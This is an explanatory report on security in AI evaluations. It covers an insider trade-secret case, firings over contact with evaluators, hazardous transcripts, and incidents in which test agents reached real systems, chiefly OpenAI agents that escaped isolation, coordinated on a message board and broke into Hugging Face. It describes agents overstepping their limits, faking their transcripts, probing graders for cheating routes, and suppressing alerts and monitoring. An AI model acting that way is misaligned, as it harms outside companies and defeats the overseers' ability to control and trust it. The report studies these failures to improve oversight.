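Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer from the previous section, already had legitimate access, unlike the Discord group, which got in from outside with an insider's help. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's systems between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said the files included chip blueprints, and that he began taking them when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.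 He later founded his own Chinese AI company.

Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

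Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August but let the trade-secret convictions stand. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him noting that nothing at the trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

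On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

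Ding was not an evaluator, but his case illustrates how long an insider can keep stealing. The trial evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it lasted almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. A more careful insider might well continue for longer. An evaluator's shorter stay would reduce this risk, provided that the access ended with the evaluation.

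The outcome also suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on the courts to deter insiders. Ding's sentence was short compared with the maximum, and it came more than three years after he stopped copying. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show whom the thief meant to help, which can be hard even when they have the stolen files.

### Confidentiality and contact with evaluators

A company that wants to prevent a case like Ding's will have strict rules about sensitive information. Those rules also cover what its employees may tell outside evaluators, which led to a public dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

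OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2 October 2026), an internal investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers then published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

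OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and committed a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

The researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in after agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully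 removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They write that employees have to guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month can get someone fired the next. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three also worry that OpenAI may retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denies.

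Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written policy that nobody had enforced before, while doing work OpenAI had asked them to do. Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared, so they can't tell whether the dismissals protected dangerous information, such as details that would help someone attack OpenAI's systems, or information that was merely embarrassing.

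OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The main official reason was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming document he shared with outside researchers six months before. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses his account, in which the company told him that a memo about security was the reason he was fired rather than warned. Most of the public detail about both disputes comes from the people who lost their jobs, so it is probably incomplete.

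Even if OpenAI was right on the facts, the dismissals could hinder evaluations. An employee who has seen a colleague fired after talking to an evaluator may ask for approval before answering each question, or may not answer at all. Waiting two days for an answer uses up much of a short evaluation, and the evaluator may never learn what the employee decided not to mention. However, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so at least in that case the contact had already produced results.

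The letter calls for clear operating procedures, which would help with both problems. If a developer writes down what its employees may send to an evaluator and who has to approve exceptions, honest employees know what is safe to share and dishonest ones can't easily claim to have misunderstood. Such a rule is easier to write for a routine test than for an investigation, where the evaluator may need the full record of what a model did before anyone knows what is in it.

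## Dangerous transcripts and test results

A transcript is the full record of a test run: the prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the actions it took. Evaluators need transcripts to check their results. But when an evaluator gets dangerous help from a model, the transcript contains that help. This makes the transcript an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

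Evaluators also keep test questions, answer keys, grading notes and reports on what they found. Some of this material stays dangerous much longer than the rest. The last column below is a rough judgement.

| What the records can contain | How someone could misuse it | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about biological or chemical weapons | Follow them to make a weapon | Indefinitely |
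| Working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) | Attack systems that still have the flaw | Until the owners fix those systems, which can take years |
| Successful jailbreaks | Get the public model to answer harmful requests | Until the developer blocks them, or longer if they work on other models |
| Test questions and answer keys | Train a model to pass the test | As long as evaluators use the test |
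| A list of the model's weak points | Choose an attack that the safeguards miss | Until the developer fixes or retires the model |
| Passwords and personal data that an agent collected | Break into accounts, or target the people concerned | Passwords until someone changes them, personal data indefinitely |

A test question about making a weapon can be hazardous even without its answer, because a good one points to a step that specialists find difficult. Passwords and personal data also get into test records when a test goes wrong. In one such test, according to Anthropic, a Claude model mistook a real company for its fictional target and downloaded user data in bulk. The transcript may contain some of that data, because transcripts include the output of the agent's commands.

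### From the test run to deletion

An agent with internet access can leak information while a test is still running. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in AISI's July tests publicly posted its login details for the code-sharing site GitHub so that other agents on the same test could use them.

An agent can also falsify the record of what it did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined transcripts of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In about 7 percent of them, the agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The researchers noticed only small, obvious trials of the technique, but couldn't rule out subtler fakes.

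A computer can grade a run by checking whether an agent found a hidden flag, but a specialist who grades a plan for acquiring a pathogen has to read it and will remember some of it. Using a model as the grader means fewer people see the plan, but if the model runs on another company's servers, that company may have a copy in its logs. What a model grader reads can also mislead it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of its own incidents. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to classify the test environment as simulated.

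The evaluator then stores the transcript, usually with backups and alongside many harmless ones. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls partly on data minimisation, which means keeping and sharing only the data the work requires. A mistake like the open folder at Anthropic's contractor could be far more serious if the folder held helpful-only transcripts.

Sharing adds more copies, and each recipient has its own staff, contractors and passwords. Publication is practically irreversible, because other people save copies and developers may train future models on them. Even a description of the test method can have unintended effects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the research paper about their own benchmark. They wrongly inferred from it that an automated grader would check their transcripts for cheating, so they tried to falsify the transcripts.

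Deleting a dangerous transcript or test result works only if everyone with a copy deletes it, including contractors and whoever runs the backups. Successful deletion also destroys the evidence of anything that went wrong.

### What old transcripts revealed

Anthropic learnt of three cases of a model getting into real organisations' systems only by going back through its records. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases and encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews.

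That search was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across another set of runs with internet access and found a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for an outside check had led the company to find a mistake in its own review before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many non-cyber evaluations and a large amount of material from training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

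The result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's judgement of what other Claude models had done. The scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, but weaker evidence that it caught kinds of incidents nobody had thought to look for.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts scanned. A developer that wanted to limit its exposure by keeping a random 1 percent of its transcripts would have had only a

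$$1-0.99^{7} \approx 0.07$$

chance of keeping even one of the seven. Incidents this rare will show up only if the developer keeps nearly everything from the tests where they could happen.

AISI, by contrast, learnt of its incident when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff started reading the agent's record within minutes. AISI then began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. According to iTnews, it has so far scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about six working years to read them all, so a review on this scale has to be largely automatic.

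Thieves could also use an archive of transcripts kept for investigators. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts average 10,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they take up about 19 TB. A thief with a 1 Gbit/s connection could copy them in less than two days.

### Ways to limit the exposure

One option is to delete every transcript after a fixed period. This limits how much a thief can take, but it also prevents anyone from checking the records later. A 90-day limit would have destroyed the transcript of the January incident months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic could then have reported three incidents in good faith, and METR could not have shown otherwise.

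Evaluators don't have to keep transcripts from every test for the same length of time. There is a good case for keeping those from cyber tests for years, because they are the most likely to show an agent attacking a real system, and the exploits in them become less useful as people fix the flaws. A model that answers written questions about pathogens without any tools has little opportunity to attack anything, but its answers stay dangerous indefinitely. Evaluators could delete those answers much sooner and keep the scores, although nobody could then regrade the test.

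Evaluators most commonly publish only summary results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, for example, reports that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at multi-step attack simulations. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the scores on the long virology tasks and the biologists' median rating, but not the plans the model wrote. This is sensible, since Anthropic shouldn't publish plans good enough to worry it. Governments may also classify some results.

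A reader can't tell from a score how the evaluator arrived at it. Fable 5 received two very different scores on the same science questions, depending on how Vals AI treated refusals. Someone who saw only one score, with no explanation of how refusals were treated, would have no reason to suspect the other existed. Summaries can also make a problem look milder than it is. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described some reckless behaviour by its models, but its testing before release did not reveal that the behaviour could be as severe as it was in the incidents. The company now plans to regularly publish what it learns about model behaviour, separately from its system cards.

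Redaction removes the dangerous passages and leaves the rest. In the record of a cyberattack, for instance, a developer could cut the exploit code but leave the agent's reasoning about whether it had permission. But readers can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous, commercially valuable or merely embarrassing. When OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, it kept the right to remove any non-public information from their report. It removed some context about how it had trained and used one of the models, citing intellectual property rather than safety.

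The investigators dealt with this by stating at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had seen the originals, so readers still have to trust the investigators but don't have to rely only on the company under investigation.

Developers can sometimes publish a full transcript. To let others build on its analysis, Anthropic released the transcript of the run it found most worrying, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

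### Reading the records on the developer's premises

A secure reading room lets outsiders see full records without taking copies away. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and the research organisation Redwood Research was similar. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

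Even an investigator with unredacted transcripts needs to know who chose them. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it supplied 1,196, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

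This check is clever because it tests one record against another. But OpenAI supplied both records, so the check would be less useful against a company determined to hide something. It also can't recover information the transcripts never contained. Most of them lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none had exact times for individual actions.

The amount of material was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost almost $150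 billion. Anthropic's scan was evidently far shallower, and developers will probably always have to choose between reading a few transcripts closely and checking many quickly.

METR's agreement with Anthropic allows more time. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The extra time should help with reading the transcripts, but still only a handful of people can verify the result.

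### Telling some people first

Staged disclosure gives the details first to the people who can limit the damage, and later to the public. AISI told GitHub about its agents' activity before publishing anything, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted other affected parties. Until the full account comes out, everyone else has to trust the early statements, which can be sincere but wrong. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so much on the models' stated beliefs.

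A developer could make a delayed release easier to trust by immediately publishing a hash of the transcript. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. When the developer releases the transcript, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the transcript hasn't been edited since the hash was published. If the developer publishes a separate hash for each passage, it can withhold some passages and still prove that the others are unaltered. But a hash would not reveal that an agent had falsified the transcript during the test.

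### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

Two sets of cryptography findings from 2026 show how the reasoning about publication changes when people already depend on a weak system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them with little risk.

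Publication allowed other people to check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic can send out the code and anyone can check whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one.

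In a second, more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

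Research and evaluation are hard to separate in this work. News reports generally call it research, and the hazardous material is new mathematics rather than the log of a standard dangerous-capability evaluation. But the companies say they made the discoveries "while testing unreleased models", and that they test cryptographic ability partly to learn what a model can do before release. An evaluation that gives a strong enough model a hard enough problem may therefore produce a new discovery.

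*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials wanted secrecy because they feared China could steal the companies' research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US government asked them to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Anyone who stole the research records would learn the method and that it works, and would save any time the companies had spent on failed approaches.

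The secrecy also did some damage. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for the move to post-quantum encryption to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, or said whether the findings broke them or only weakened some of the assumptions behind them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Without these details, people online spread increasingly dire theories, including that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

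The case for openness rests on how people come to trust cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography's strength comes from decades of open research, peer review and attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), made a related point in July. He thinks there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding flaws, because the world is already replacing its older encryption.

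Goldwasser objects to slowing down the research itself, but she supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, so her position is compatible with withholding the method for now. It is less clear whether the companies should also have kept quiet about severity. A sentence about it would have given attackers some idea of where to focus, but it would probably also have prevented some of the panic.

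The method may not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. Once most of them have moved, publishing the method should do much less harm, although anyone who has stored old encrypted messages might still be able to read them. Waiting wouldn't make it safer to publish instructions for making a pathogen in the same way, because people can't replace their bodies as they can replace encryption.

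## The OpenAI test that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. OpenAI staff were running the test on OpenAI's systems, so better vetting of outside evaluators would not have prevented the break-in.

### The test and its missing safeguards

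The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets software with a specified flaw and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden flag.

Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, and the other was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that it had reduced both models' refusals and switched off the production classifiers.

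OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents got around the network restrictions and shared information on an improvised message board.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents also ran without the production system prompts, which tell a model to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during much of its training and internal coding. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, acknowledges that this monitoring was not running on these tests.

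It made sense for OpenAI to switch off the classifiers, but not to leave out the other safeguards. The agents could still have attacked the software they were given if OpenAI had instructed them to leave other companies alone and used a monitor to alert staff when they strayed. OpenAI later found that its production system prompt and the software around it could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the prompt doesn't also lower scores on the tasks themselves, OpenAI gained nothing by leaving it out.

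### The warnings and the break-in

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this and some of the message-board activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
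| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and staff find that someone has gained administrator control of it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login details and use them to break in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
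| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI's repairs to the test environment in early July wiped the message board but did not change what the research model had learnt to do there. The model had been in training while that board existed, and by 8 July its agents had built another.

OpenAI's 19 July alert concerned unusual activity on its own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken longer to realise what had happened, although Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

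Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack on its systems. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't determine. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack, because nobody there knew about it.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached the live product.

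OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its own customers' datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, with login details that were already publicly exposed. They used one account as a relay and another as storage for the attack, and only read data from the other two.

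On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster in OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to a service OpenAI had already repaired.

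### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Task for task, an unsolved one was about

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Some of these unsolved tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators have said that a fraction may be, because it isn't always clear whether a flaw in a program can be exploited. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. The agent that started the main message board was asking for help with an impossible task.

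An agent with an impossible task has no honest way to succeed, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. One would expect this if agents turn to illegitimate approaches after running out of legitimate ones.

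Training had made this worse. The agents in May also faced tasks they could not complete as intended, because the tasks depended on online files they had no permission to fetch. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks there either. Training sometimes rewarded agents for finding a forbidden way round such an obstacle, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

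OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had solved. Even if only one in 1,000 of those found a way to contact the others, about four would have done so, and one was enough to create the message board. Once the board existed, agents that could never have reached the internet alone could copy the method from those that had.

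It is hard to say which of these causes mattered most, but some would be easier to remove than others. Shorter runs would make a test safer but might miss what a patient attacker could do with the model. Removing impossible tasks would lose nothing, since every model fails them, but an evaluator can't easily tell them from valuable tasks that next year's model will solve. Evaluators could compromise by running the unsolved tasks separately, with fewer agents and closer supervision. Before July, OpenAI had the results it needed to identify all 198 of these tasks.

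### What the agents were after

OpenAI said in July that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents seem to have broken in mainly for clues about how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, but they kept going because they mistakenly believed the grader would check for cheating.

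Much of the evidence for this is the agents' own reasoning, which can mislead, but their behaviour also supports it, because an agent trying only to get the answer could have submitted it days earlier. OpenAI largely agrees in its August summary, and adds that its grader checked only the flag. The attack therefore could not have improved any agent's score.

So a better-protected answer key would probably not have prevented the attack. Telling the agents exactly how OpenAI would grade them might have prevented it. But then many would presumably have submitted flags they hadn't earned, and OpenAI would have overestimated their ability. A safer approach is to let an agent report that a task seems impossible and give it credit for stopping if it is right.

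About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

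The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, though no human had given any. A few agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Their objections had little effect on the other agents, and no alert from them reached OpenAI's staff in time.

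### What the investigators could not check

The investigation by METR and Redwood is the main independent evidence about the incident. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's network, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to confirm it.

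METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators acknowledged that a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did is fairly strong evidence, but their account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI.

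### Alerts that did not stop the test

Even by OpenAI's own account, the company missed several chances. The team that saw the message board in late May was not the team that handled the July outage, and those who led the July response didn't realise that agents were communicating with one another. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the right evaluation and found that its agents were using a message board, but let it continue.

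Their reasons aren't public. One likely difficulty is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so network scanning that would be alarming in most programs could look like a sign that the ExploitGym test was working. Responders needed to know which systems the agent was allowed to access, and a written list would have made the decision much easier.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the team did get an alert two weeks before the breach, and an earlier warning helps only if someone then stops the test.

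### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules address that decision. When an alert is of the most severe kind, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was real, so staff would have been expected to pause the test under this rule if someone had classed the alert as that severe. OpenAI is also building a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody responds.

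OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If OpenAI meets its targets, a dangerous run should be stopped about an hour after the flag, compared with the roughly 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

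OpenAI now requires high-risk agents in its test environments to run inside isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions. It has barred them from reaching the internet directly or through another system, and they can use only a controlled service that supplies stored web content. The company is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in these environments. It blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July.

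The research model's weights were another concern, because anyone who stole them would have a model with a proven ability to hack real companies. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of related models and secured their weights. On 29 July it found another copy from the same family still in light use. It has since moved the affected copies from their original locations into restricted storage. The six-day gap suggests that it is harder to track every copy than to restrict access to known ones.

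OpenAI also paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It is now training models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for help or stop. This may be the most useful change for evaluations, since it gives agents less reason to break out. GPT-6 Astra's clean result on OpenAI's later test of overstepping is encouraging, but OpenAI designed that test after the incident, and the model may behave differently in a situation nobody expected. Reducing the number of attackers a hundredfold would still have left seven of the 700.

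*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rule about responding to alerts doesn't help if an agent can prevent them, which is a good reason to keep the network restrictions separate from the monitors.

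### California's lawsuit

State governments had started asking questions well before then. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by several states, but wrongly calls the experimental model "released". The model was for internal use only, so rules about released products may not cover it.

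California sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

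OpenAI's own documents give this argument some support. The company wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day that some "should have". Foreseeing that an agent might escape is different from foreseeing that hundreds would organise an attack on a particular company, but foreseeing the escape may be enough in California.

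The two sides seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learnt of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert came first and it contacted Hugging Face, which then helped confirm the link. Either way, OpenAI made the connection about a week after the attack ended.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint puts the number of publicly disclosed incidents at 27. Outsiders can't tell how serious the undisclosed ones were. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe or large as the Hugging Face attack, but its review was still under way. The state accuses it of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.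 OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other developers have disclosed break-ins during tests, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate or its public statements accurate.

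The state is asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure, but an order governing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more.

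Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No hearing or ruling has been widely reported since.

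## Outside evaluators' tests that reached real people and companies

The Hugging Face break-in began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, but agents also acted against real people and companies in tests by outside evaluators. Agents had internet access by mistake in tests built by the cybersecurity company Irregular, while AISI gave its agents access on purpose. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes the most recent case, three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs. They happened during an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

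| | Irregular | AISI | Epoch AI's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Retrieve hidden data from fictional targets | Break into three simulated networks | Alignment evaluation |
| Instructions | The exercise is a simulation without internet access | Attack the listed networks, leave certain systems alone | Not in Epoch AI's summary |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Enough to reach Epoch AI's site |
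| Detection | Anthropic searched its old transcripts | Security staff noticed unusual traffic | Not in Epoch AI's summary |
| Known harm | Agents broke into real systems, took data and deleted records | None found | The agents accessed no private data |

### The fictional company with a real website

Irregular tests models for AI developers before release, usually by running thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one evaluation that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The agent had to explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

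Irregular's engineers invented a name for the simulated company. They usually check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The agents' instructions gave the name and the simulated company's internal addresses. Most agents went to those addresses, but a few went to the real website, exploited its weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a production database. One agent went to another site with a similar name and obtained credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

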